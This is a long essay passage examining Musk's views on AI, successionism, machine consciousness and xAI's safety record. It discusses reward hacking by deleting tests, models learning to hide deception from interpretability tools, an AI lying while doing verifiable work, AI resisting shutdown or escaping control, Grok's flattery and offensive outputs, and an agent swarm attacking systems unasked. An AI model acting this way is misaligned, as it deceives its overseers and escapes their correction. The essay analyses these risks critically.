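Musk's largest effect on people in poor countries came through his work in government. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, which helped close USAID, the main American foreign aid agency. Musk joked that he and his staff had spent a weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". He was one of several people responsible, since Trump had ordered an aid freeze on his first day in office and the State Department chose which programmes to cancel permanently.

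*The worlds first trillionaire is a killer*, a hostile opinion piece, collects several estimates of how many people the cuts would kill. A tracker that Brooke Nichols of Boston University helped create projected more than 780,000 deaths, mostly of children, from malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and other causes. Researchers writing in *Nature* projected 163,500 child deaths a year. A study in *The Lancet* projected about 14 million deaths of adults and children by 2030.

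Musk and the administration rejected such claims. In March 2025 Musk posted that nobody had died because of what he called a brief pause in funding, and in May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress that no children were dying on his watch. The estimates come from models, not from counts of deaths. They depend on how many programmes stopped, how many patients found treatment elsewhere, and how much other donors and local governments contributed. The *Lancet* figure is the least certain because it relies on the past relationship between American aid and death rates, and death rates in countries that received more aid may have been falling partly for other reasons.

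These are good reasons to doubt any exact number, but they don't support the claim that nobody died. Clinics had been keeping people alive with drugs that the United States paid for, and some of those clinics closed. Even if the Boston tracker's estimate were ten times too high, the toll would still be 78,000.

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired effective altruism, concluded that someone who was "altruistic at all" would have paid more attention to the effect on hundreds of millions of people. The money saved by the cuts did not go to AI safety or to preparing for pandemics. The cuts therefore lack the defense a strong longtermist might offer, that even deaths on this scale matter less than a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Some of the cancelled work had protected against pandemics. At a cabinet meeting in February 2025, Musk said that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola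 prevention and immediately restored it. Current and former aid officials disputed that the work had fully resumed.

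## Could machines carry consciousness in place of humans?

If machines can be conscious, consciousness might survive human extinction. Google co-founder Larry Page, once a close friend of Musk's, raised this possibility with him at one of Musk's birthday parties. Musk hated the idea and has retold the argument ever since.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, dates the party to 2013. Musk argued that AI without safeguards might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and asked why a machine's consciousness,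 if it could have one, would not be just as valuable. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased towards his own species, and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, date the quarrel to July 2015. They interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party. In their version, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that in that case humans were doomed. Metz and colleagues also report the insult, but not the exchange about whether machine consciousness would be worth as much as ours. The account of that exchange comes from Isaacson, who doesn't say in the extract who described it to him.

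Musk told the story again in April 2026, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. He placed the conversation in 2015, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), and made Page sound much harsher. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk was under oath, but he had a stake in the story because it explained why he had wanted OpenAI to exist. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes the story as "oft-told".

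There is better evidence for Page's general outlook. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes the quotation in extracts from a Wall Street Journal essay. So Page very probably did welcome digital successors, but it is much less certain that he was content for them to exterminate us, because only Musk says so.

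### Consciousness as such

Page's question reveals a gap in Musk's argument, which values consciousness as such and so gives no reason to prefer humans. If what matters is that somebody is conscious, a galaxy of conscious machines would do as well as a galaxy of people. Musk could reply that machines will never be conscious, which is a factual claim, or that he cares more about humans, which is a statement of loyalty. He gave the second reply when he called himself pro-human.

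Page's conclusion doesn't follow either. Even if two people are equally valuable, no one is entitled to kill one of them to make room for the other. To conclude that machines may replace us because their minds would matter as much as ours, Page must also assume that minds are interchangeable, so that the universe loses nothing when a new one takes an old one's place. Tegmark shows that a person can reject this assumption. SuperSummary describes him as wanting to keep the flame of consciousness alive, whether biological or artificial, yet he leads an organisation that tries to protect humanity from AI.

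Musk has spoken sometimes of preserving human consciousness and sometimes of preserving digital consciousness too. In March 2023 he asked Isaacson how to make sure "that human consciousness survives". But according to Summify's machine-made summary of one of his talks, he said that a Mars settlement would prolong consciousness and intelligence "both biological and digital". In his February 2026 memo on combining SpaceX with xAI, he looked forward to a "sentient sun".

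Musk has also proposed a measure on which machines could hardly score. Gizmodo quotes him as hoping that AI will optimise for "the future light cone of neurotransmitter tonnage". The light cone is everything that events today can ever affect. Computer chips contain no neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Taken literally, the measure would counter Page's argument, but it would probably also rank a sperm whale, which has a much larger brain, above any human.

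### The case for successors

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main bearer of value. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Journal that few people believe this, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". One of the view's most distinguished supporters is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025.

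Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether any parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. He sees nothing sacred about human DNA and points out that most species die out eventually. He thinks human extinction "would be OK" if humans were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be.

The comparison with children is appealing because parents expect their children to outlive them and disagree with them, but parents don't usually agree to be killed by their children. Sutton uses the analogy to argue for letting go, while Musk used it in court to argue for bringing the child up well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk saying that nobody can control a very smart child once it grows up, but that parents can instil values such as honesty and integrity.

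Sutton is right about DNA, but hardly anyone values the molecule. People value other people, and the extinction of the dinosaurs and the dodo doesn't make human extinction acceptable. His argument also depends mostly on the condition that the universe would be better without us. Nobody could know that before handing over to machines, and if the guess were wrong, nobody would be left to reverse the decision.

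Page's idea that the best minds should win is flawed in a different way, because "best" has two meanings. A mind might be best at acquiring energy and territory without living a good life or treating others well. The Journal's essay calls Page's idea a version of "might makes right".

Arena's *The Silicon Man* gives successionism a more inspiring form, in which building superintelligence could be the purpose of the human species. An obvious objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined humans discovering that aliens had bred them for food. That would be a purpose, but nobody would find it a satisfying meaning of life. *The Silicon Man* argues that creating greater minds is different because it is grand, and because today's AI models learn from almost everything people have written, so ordinary lives contribute to it. The greater minds could then look for whatever meaning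 the universe has.

This argument ought to trouble Musk because it is close to his own philosophy of curiosity. If machines turn out to be much better than people at understanding the universe, curiosity gives humans a reason to build them, but curiosity alone doesn't explain why humans should continue existing afterwards.

### What can be said for humans

Musk replied that he likes humanity. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a preference is a prejudice. Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" well known in the 1970s by comparing the neglect of animals' suffering to racism. Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without humans, and thought the right question to ask a person who sided with them would be "Which side are you on?"

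Williams makes a good case that people may defend themselves without first proving that they are the most valuable beings. Parents save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and this doesn't mean they think the stranger's child is worthless. But such loyalty gives an impartial observer no reason to favor humans, and Musk usually presents the light of consciousness as something that matters to the whole universe. Loyalty also doesn't justify cruelty to machines if they turn out to have feelings.

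A stronger reply is that more than eight billion people are alive and nearly all of them want to go on living. An AI that killed them would wrong them, however happy it was afterwards. On the person-affecting view, this is enough to make replacing them wrong, because nobody would miss out if the happy machines were never created. On the total view, enough happy machines could outweigh the loss, unless people have rights that nobody may override to increase total wellbeing.

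Succession might also happen peacefully. Suppose people had fewer and fewer children over several centuries while machines took over their work, until the last human died in comfortable old age. This would violate nobody's right to life, but people would still lose something many of them care about, the continuation of their families, languages and projects. Lanier has heard AI researchers dismiss this concern as a bias because they think having children makes people too committed to the human species, though having children might equally help people understand what would be lost.

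It is also uncertain whether machine successors would preserve humans. The Arena writer concedes that a superintelligence could destroy us without hating us, if it were as indifferent to us as builders are to an ant colony. Musk told Isaacson he hopes an AI devoted to truth would preserve humans because "we are an interesting part of the universe". Sutton grants that we are the most interesting part of the universe now, but asks whether there might come a time when we no longer are. If that happened, humans would lose the protection that Musk hopes being interesting will give them.

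### From warning to measure of success

A *bootloader* is a small program that runs when someone switches on a computer, loads the operating system, and then stops. On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". He had just recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. A post on the blog kottke.org, titled *Superintelligence*, presented the tweet as a succinct summary of the book.

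On 2 April 2025 Musk wrote, "As I mentioned several years ago, it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological ...". This time he expressed neither hope nor regret. The Arena article treats this as a sign that he had given up, but the post is only a forecast, and people often predict things they don't want.

By October 2026 Musk was talking about superintelligence more warmly. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that after President Trump issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", Musk posted on 4 October that he preferred the new term and would rename one of his companies to match. On 5 October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described how he had recast his old warning. It paraphrased him as saying that humanity's success "could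 involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth", though he still had concerns about safety.

Musk's values have changed, not only his expectations. In 2014 he hoped that humans were more than a bootloader. In 2026 he allowed that serving as one might be a way for humanity to succeed, only six months after telling a court that Page's attitude was insane.

The two statements are barely compatible. A bootloader stays on the computer after it has run, and humans might likewise live on after starting something greater. Musk described such a future in an interview with Isaacson broadcast on 20 October. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he said that AI might still threaten humanity's existence and that he had never denied this. He doubted that people could keep control of machines far more intelligent than they are, and expected such machines to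 treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule us.

Judging by his own testimony, Musk now differs from Page mainly in wanting humans to survive. He seems ready to accept that humans will stop being in charge, and perhaps that machines will do most of the travelling to other stars. But losing control could itself threaten human survival, much as chimpanzees are endangered mostly because humans wanted their forests for something else.

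### Whether anyone would be there

The argument so far depends on the assumption that machines could be conscious. If they can't, Page's question is moot. An AI might prove theorems, build ships and fill the galaxy with industry without feeling anything. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a world of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them a "Disneyland without children". By Musk's standard this would be the worst possible result, because his own rockets would have helped to spread machines that aren't conscious.

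If the machines weren't conscious, that would also be hard to notice. Nobody has a test for consciousness that works on machines, and an AI model's statements about itself are poor evidence. The model learned to write from people, who often describe their feelings, and its developers then trained it to talk about its own nature in particular ways. A model could say it was in pain without feeling any, or deny having feelings because its developers trained it to.

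In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues look at how machines work instead. They ask what each of the main scientific theories of human consciousness would require of a computer. According to global workspace theory, for example, people become conscious of something when a part of the mind with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Researchers can check whether an AI system has anything similar, which would count as an indicator of consciousness. In a 2023 report that used the same approach, the group concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators.

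Their method relies on the assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive and on the body's constant work to keep itself going. If he is right, a perfect computer model of a brain might not feel anything, just as a perfect computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

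Experiments on people have not settled which theory of consciousness to trust. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of two rival theories, published a joint test of them in *Nature*. The group agreed on what each theory predicted, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Some important predictions of each theory failed.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models can detect their own internal states. He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This is hard to explain only as imitation of human writing, since nothing in the text revealed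 the concept. But a system can monitor its own states without experiencing them, as a car does when it warns that the oil is low, and Lindsey did not claim to have found consciousness.

In 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a model that combines many theories and kinds of evidence into a probability that a system is conscious. On balance, the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for simple early chatbots. AI has changed a great deal since 2024, so we can infer little from this result about today's most capable systems, and nothing about machines that might one day travel to other stars.

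AI companies disagree about how to treat their models while nobody knows whether AI is conscious. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which applies only in extreme cases, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had since called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

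Suleyman may be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness. If machines felt pain and resisted being switched off, that would be a good reason not to build them, but it would not justify pretending that they felt nothing. Anthropic's rule has few drawbacks if the machines cannot suffer. Neither position supports successionism. If Suleyman is right, replacing humans with machines like today's would extinguish the light of consciousness, and if Anthropic is right, it would risk doing so, with unknown odds.

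Merging with machines would not avoid the question of whether machines can be conscious. Musk told the court that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", and Page also expected humans and AI to merge. As long as an implant assists a living brain, the person presumably stays conscious. But if people gradually replaced the brain itself, they would need to know whether the replacement could feel.

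Intelligent but unconscious machines could outnumber humans without ending consciousness. According to Arena, Musk estimates that at least 99 percent of all future intelligence will be digital. The remaining one percent could still be more people than are alive today, provided the machines leave them enough room.

### One percent of a thousand

A successionist might answer that certainty isn't necessary. Suppose humanity could choose between a future with only humans, which is sure to go well, and a future with only machines, which would contain a thousand times as many minds. The machines have just a 1 percent chance of being conscious. If the human future is worth 1, the machine future has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, despite a 99 percent chance that it contains nobody.

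The multiplication is correct, and the usual complaint about tiny probabilities has little force here, since people rightly take 1 percent risks seriously. The gap in numbers could also be far larger. Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is a million billion times his estimate for biological people. At that ratio, the machines would have the higher expected value even if the chance that they were conscious was one in a hundred billion.

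The main problem is that the choice leaves out other options humanity has. The table adds two of them. Humans could keep a tenth of the resources and leave the rest to machines, or they could wait to decide until they know whether machines are conscious.

| Choice | Value if machines are conscious (1%) | Value if they are not (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines only | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
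| Humans keep a tenth | 900.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Find out first | 1,000 | 1 | 10.99 |

Finding out first whether machines can be conscious is better than replacing humans at once, and it removes the 99 percent chance of a universe without consciousness. Waiting would lose very little, since on Ord's figures a thousand-year delay would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range. Even someone who cared only about the total number of conscious minds should therefore want humans to stay in charge until they understand consciousness much better. If they never did, sharing the universe with machines would give up only 9 percent of the expected value of a full handover and guarantee that somebody was conscious.

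The example also assumes that a conscious machine's life would be as good as a human's, but it might be miserable. Suppose conscious machines would either all have good lives or all have lives as bad as the good ones would be good. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected value of the machine future would be zero. For the machine future to be worth more than the human one, the chance of good lives would have to be above 55 percent, and nobody has evidence for a figure like that.

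Nobody knows whether 1 percent is the right initial estimate of the chance that machines would be conscious. If the machine future had a thousand times as many minds as the human one, it would have more conscious minds in expectation only if that chance were above 0.1 percent. Seth and Butlin could reasonably give very different estimates. An estimate that reflects ignorance can help people decide how careful to be, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

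The calculation does support taking the welfare of machines seriously. A 1 percent chance of creating a thousand times as many suffering minds would be terrible by the same arithmetic, and avoiding it doesn't require handing the future over to machines. Musk's rule for aliens, that people should assume they are alone until shown otherwise, also weighs against such a handover. Applied to machines, the rule means assuming, when humanity's survival is at stake, that they can't carry on consciousness in our place.

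## From warning about AI to building it: Musk's reasons

Musk has warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity, but he has also helped found OpenAI, founded xAI and told SpaceX's staff that they must win at AI. The goal of keeping consciousness going doesn't settle whether he should warn about AI or build it. Someone with that goal might try to slow AI down, prepare a refuge from it, build it before less careful people can, or design it to preserve humanity. Musk has supported all four, and each requires a further belief about AI or the people who build it.

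| Date | What Musk said or did | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Discussed Mars as a refuge with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind | Escape |
| October 2014 | Compared developing AI to summoning a demon | Caution |
| December 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google | Racing |
| March 2023 | Signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause | Caution |
| July 2023 | Announced xAI, which aims to understand the universe | Racing and design |
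| February 2026 | Said that humans would not stay in control of AI | Design |
| August 2026 | Told SpaceX's staff that they must win at AI | Racing and design |
| September 2026 | Agreed that AI companies should slow down | Caution |

Musk's warnings about AI and his efforts to build it overlap too much to be explained by a gradual change of mind. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed the pause letter within about two weeks of each other. In 2026 his call to win and his agreement that everyone should slow down came only a month apart.

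### Slowing down

Musk suggested at MIT in October 2014 that governments should regulate AI. In 2023 he signed a letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

Under Bostrom's rule on delay, almost any wait is worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. But a slowdown does that only if researchers use the time well and nobody less careful overtakes the people who wait. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the 2023 proposal did not meet the first condition. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous systems. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's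 models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic was training its own models in 2023, so Amodei is not an impartial judge of whether it should have stopped. Governments could also have used a pause to hire inspectors and write laws, which takes years however advanced the technology is.

The leading companies did not pause. Musk's signature is weak evidence that he was willing to make sacrifices for safety, because xAI didn't yet have a model and a pause would have given him a chance to catch up with OpenAI. His support for SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence, because the bill would have applied to xAI too. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, but California's governor vetoed it.

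Conscious machines could, without humans, meet Musk's goal of extending consciousness, so fear of AI justifies caution only if the AI might be unconscious, if its life might be bad, or if humans matter in their own right. Musk didn't have to choose among these reasons in his early warnings, which were about human extinction, but he does now that he counts digital minds as well.

### Mars as a refuge

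In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at SpaceX and told him that people should settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. In the accounts by Isaacson and by Metz and colleagues, Hassabis then brought up AI, saying that superintelligent machines might follow the settlers and destroy them there too, and Musk was speechless. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, Musk himself suggested Mars as a refuge from hostile AI, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

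Soon afterwards Musk invested in DeepMind, partly to monitor its work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Hassabis's answer supposedly made Musk realise he could not ignore AI even with a colony on Mars.

Mars would be a refuge from a hostile AI only if the AI were unable or unwilling to get there and were absent from the settlers' own machines. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the second problem with Musk. He pointed out that Grok would be on the ship and asked why, if AI was the main danger, it wouldn't come along.

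Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said the important thing was consciousness, and that most future intelligence would be AI. Patel asked whether this meant machines on Mars could keep the light of consciousness going if something happened to the humans. Musk said he was very pro-human and wanted to make sure humans were at least "along for the ride".

This answer removes Hassabis's objection by changing what Mars is for. AI reaching Mars would defeat its purpose as a refuge for people, but may be what makes it succeed as an outpost for intelligence of any kind. Musk also told Patel that robots would do most of the colonising of the galaxy, so AI would not need to follow people to another planet, because it would travel with them or arrive first.

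A self-sufficient city is also very unlikely to exist in time to serve as a refuge. Musk told Patel that AI might exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in five or six years.

### Building it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's legal fight with OpenAI. Musk helped launch OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. He has said he wanted it to exist because of his quarrel with Google's Larry Page.

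This argument needs more than the claim that AI is inevitable. The careful group must have a real chance of winning, its AI must be safer than the one that would otherwise have come first, and its entry must not make everybody else hurry. Suppose a rival's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability b and yours with a lower probability a. If joining the race gives you a chance s of finishing first, but the extra competition adds h to the risk whoever wins, then joining makes the world safer only when

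s(b − a) > h

If a rival's AI would carry a 20 percent risk, yours would carry 10 percent, and you have a one in four chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But if the added competition raises the risk by three points, joining increases it by half a point overall, even though you are the more careful builder.

OpenAI's history shows how badly such a plan can go by the standards of Musk, one of its founders. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The attempt to balance Google therefore led to three more companies competing to build the most powerful AI. Musk later sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its purpose. If he is right, a founder's good intentions do little to guarantee how an AI company will behave once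 it succeeds.

Musk returned to the racing argument in August 2026. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report by The Information about Musk's first meeting with the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought. Musk told them that AI would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

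Landymore thinks Musk's reasoning makes no sense, because if AI is going to escape control whoever builds it, it doesn't matter who builds it first. He compares it to arguing that we might as well build the biggest bomb because nuclear armageddon is coming anyway. He adds that Musk didn't even claim that his company was the only one people could trust.

Musk had made a similar claim earlier that month, in the speech to SpaceX's staff that 瓦砾村夫 translated. He repeated his courtroom comparison of AI to a very smart child, whom parents can teach but not control. He said SpaceX had gathered some of the best people on Earth in ability, morality and kindness, and that an AI that was in some sense their child would be very good. SpaceX would train Grok on all the company's information, he said, which would make the staff Grok's parents.

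The argument is coherent, since a builder who expects to lose control might still care a great deal about which values the AI has when that happens. But it depends on the claim that SpaceX would pass on better values than its rivals, and Musk gave his audience little reason to believe that except praise. Staff at every AI company probably think well of themselves, and if each company races because it trusts its own people most, they will all race.

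It's also unclear how the staff's kindness would be passed on to Grok. Engineering drawings and test reports contain very little about how to treat the weak. A child grows up with its parents and depends on them for years, whereas developers train an AI on huge amounts of text from strangers and then reward it for solving problems.

Winning may be the hardest condition to meet. Musk told staff that SpaceX had built the most powerful AI training cluster in the world. But in February 2026 reporting by The Verge, which Mowshowitz quotes, a former xAI employee thought the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and doing nothing fundamentally different from its competitors. A company that trails the leaders adds to the pressure to race but doesn't determine whose values prevail.

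### An AI that finds humans interesting

Musk's most distinctive idea about AI is that curiosity could make it safe. He explained it at length to Patel and Patel's co-host, John Collison. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk thinks an AI that really shared this mission would look after humanity.

1. To understand the universe, an AI must be curious, and it must continue to exist.
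2. Understanding requires intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. The AI would therefore want more of both, in more varieties and for as long as possible.
3. It would be curious about where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to survive and expand.
4. It would have to care about the truth, because a deluded mind only thinks that it understands.

Musk presented this as a hope. He said that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He called it the best goal he could think of for giving humanity a great future.

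Patel challenged the third step, saying that humans also want to understand the universe but aren't spreading chimpanzees through it. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have made protected areas for them instead, and he would tell Isaacson much the same in October. But this comparison doesn't support Musk's promise that humanity would expand, because chimpanzees in a reserve don't.

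Musk then compared Earth with Mars, which he loves but finds "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks. He argued that an AI would learn more from watching humanity develop than from more rocks. Patel accepted that people are more interesting than rocks, but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever else an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that killing everyone would give the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and destroy all the information humanity contains.

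Musk said earlier in the interview that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, which strengthens his point. An AI that could use the Sun's entire output would give up only that fraction by leaving our sunlight alone, and if it cared about us even slightly, the sacrifice would be worth making.

But sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources once it had expanded into space. Before it left Earth, nearly all the factories, power stations and chips it could use would be in places where people live. Humans might also try to switch it off or build a competitor, which would give it a reason to remove them however few resources they used. And if it cared nothing for them, even a small saving in resources would be a reason to remove them.

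Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humans only with dull alternatives. An AI whose goal was the most interesting universe possible would consider everything it could do with the available matter and energy, and leaving humans alone to see what happens is unlikely to be the most interesting option. If identical robots were boring, it could make varied ones. If humans did turn out to be the most interesting material, it might make their lives more interesting still, in ways they might not enjoy.

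Mowshowitz also notices that Musk's goal changes along the way, from understanding the universe to keeping it interesting. The two aims can conflict, because a universe is easier to understand when less is going on in it. For example, Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go has its simplest answer if the answer is "nowhere".

Even an AI with exactly the curiosity Musk wants would not need eight billion people. Scientists find mice fascinating but still keep them in cages. A few thousand humans, or very detailed records of the dead, might satisfy such an AI.

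Truth-seeking doesn't create goodwill. Patel observed that Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries, so someone can be careful about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk said those scientists had to be truth-seeking to make their technology work, and that people trapped in a system do their physics within it. He gave the example of Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row in Nazi Germany for preferring the Moon to weapons. Patel replied, "But then he helped them". The example supports Patel's point, because the understanding of physics that made von Braun's rockets fly didn't stop him from building them for Hitler.

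Musk doesn't expect to correct such a mistake later. If there were a million times more machine intelligence than human intelligence, he said, it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of it. He would rely on the AI's values instead, and joked that he would remind Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." Mowshowitz credits him for facing the loss of control, but objects that he still plans to build the AI. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who points out that humanity could instead ban the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Musk's plan is reasonable only if the alternatives have failed.

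### Teaching an AI not to lie

Musk's main fear about the values of an AI such as xAI's Grok is that its makers will force it to say things it doesn't believe, for instance to be politically correct. He thinks this could drive it insane. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from knowing what it was. HAL concluded that it should deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz instead concludes that a machine may do exactly what people asked for without doing what they wanted. His reading is more worrying for Musk, because a machine could also carry out the order to "understand the universe" in ways nobody wanted.

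Patel pointed out that most of the computing in this kind of training has little to do with politics. Developers reward a model for solving problems, but it can learn to get the reward without solving them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and a model might do it by deleting a test that its program would have failed. Reward hacking becomes harder to catch as AI takes on work that people can't check, such as designing a rocket engine.

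Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", because nobody can fool physics about whether an engine works. Patel noted that an AI could build a perfect engine while lying to people about what else it was doing. Testing the engine would show that it works but would not reveal the lie. Musk replied that humans already fool each other all the time.

He also had a more practical proposal, which was to build tools that look inside an AI's "mind" and trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its cause, as programmers use a debugger to find a faulty line of code. xAI is working on such tools, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. Patel asked what he was waiting for before expanding the programme a hundredfold. Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, but then turned to his dislike of the words "researcher" and "lab" and never said how many people worked on the tools.

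Such tools could be very useful, though Mowshowitz worries about how Musk would use them. If developers punish a model whenever the tools detect a deceptive thought, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to think in ways the tools don't detect. Mowshowitz calls this kind of training the "Most Forbidden Technique", and it can ruin the tools.

### Safety at xAI

If people will eventually lose control of AI, the outcome depends on how well its makers do their work beforehand. Musk's company, xAI, has a poor record. Landymore reports that its chatbot, Grok, has made racist statements, called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler, ranted about white supremacist conspiracy theories and praised Musk suspiciously often. These failures, especially the flattery of Musk, show that xAI has had trouble giving Grok the rigorous honesty that his theory requires, though they don't prove that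 a later, more capable system would be dangerous.

In February 2026, two of xAI's co-founders announced within about a day of each other that they were leaving. Former employees told The Verge, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, that the company had let its safety team go and had little review left beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. One said "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said engineers released changes straight to the public, for a long time without human review, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship.

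These are anonymous accounts from people who had left, and Musk said some departures were part of a reorganisation. But the new organisation chart he posted did not mention a safety team. When Mowshowitz shared the quotations, Musk responded, "Everyone's job is safety," and said it was not the task of some fake department that exists to soothe outsiders. He said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest car and the safest rocket.

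According to Mowshowitz, both companies do have safety specialists, including a flight safety team at SpaceX. He agrees that everyone should care about safety, but thinks a company also needs staff whose only job is safety. Otherwise engineers have to choose between safety and their deadlines, and Musk says he sets deadlines that he expects to miss half the time.

Musk's experience with rockets may mislead him about AI. In August he reminded staff, in 瓦砾村夫's translation, that SpaceX blew up three rockets before one reached orbit. Engineers learned from each explosion and tried again. That method works when a failure destroys only a rocket, but it would not work with the AI Musk describes, because people could not recall it.

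New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, SpaceX and the social network X, alleging that xAI's Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that staff warnings were ignored, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has tested the claims yet. If they are true, even Grok's basic filters did not work well enough.

The New York City Council subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit on 28 September to testify, in person or through a representative, about AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google sent people to the hearing on 5 October, but SpaceX did not. The company agreed to appear only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. It testified on 16 October, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting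 on AI safety* (2026).

### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, a month after telling staff to win, Musk endorsed a plan to slow down AI development. In an essay that day, Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

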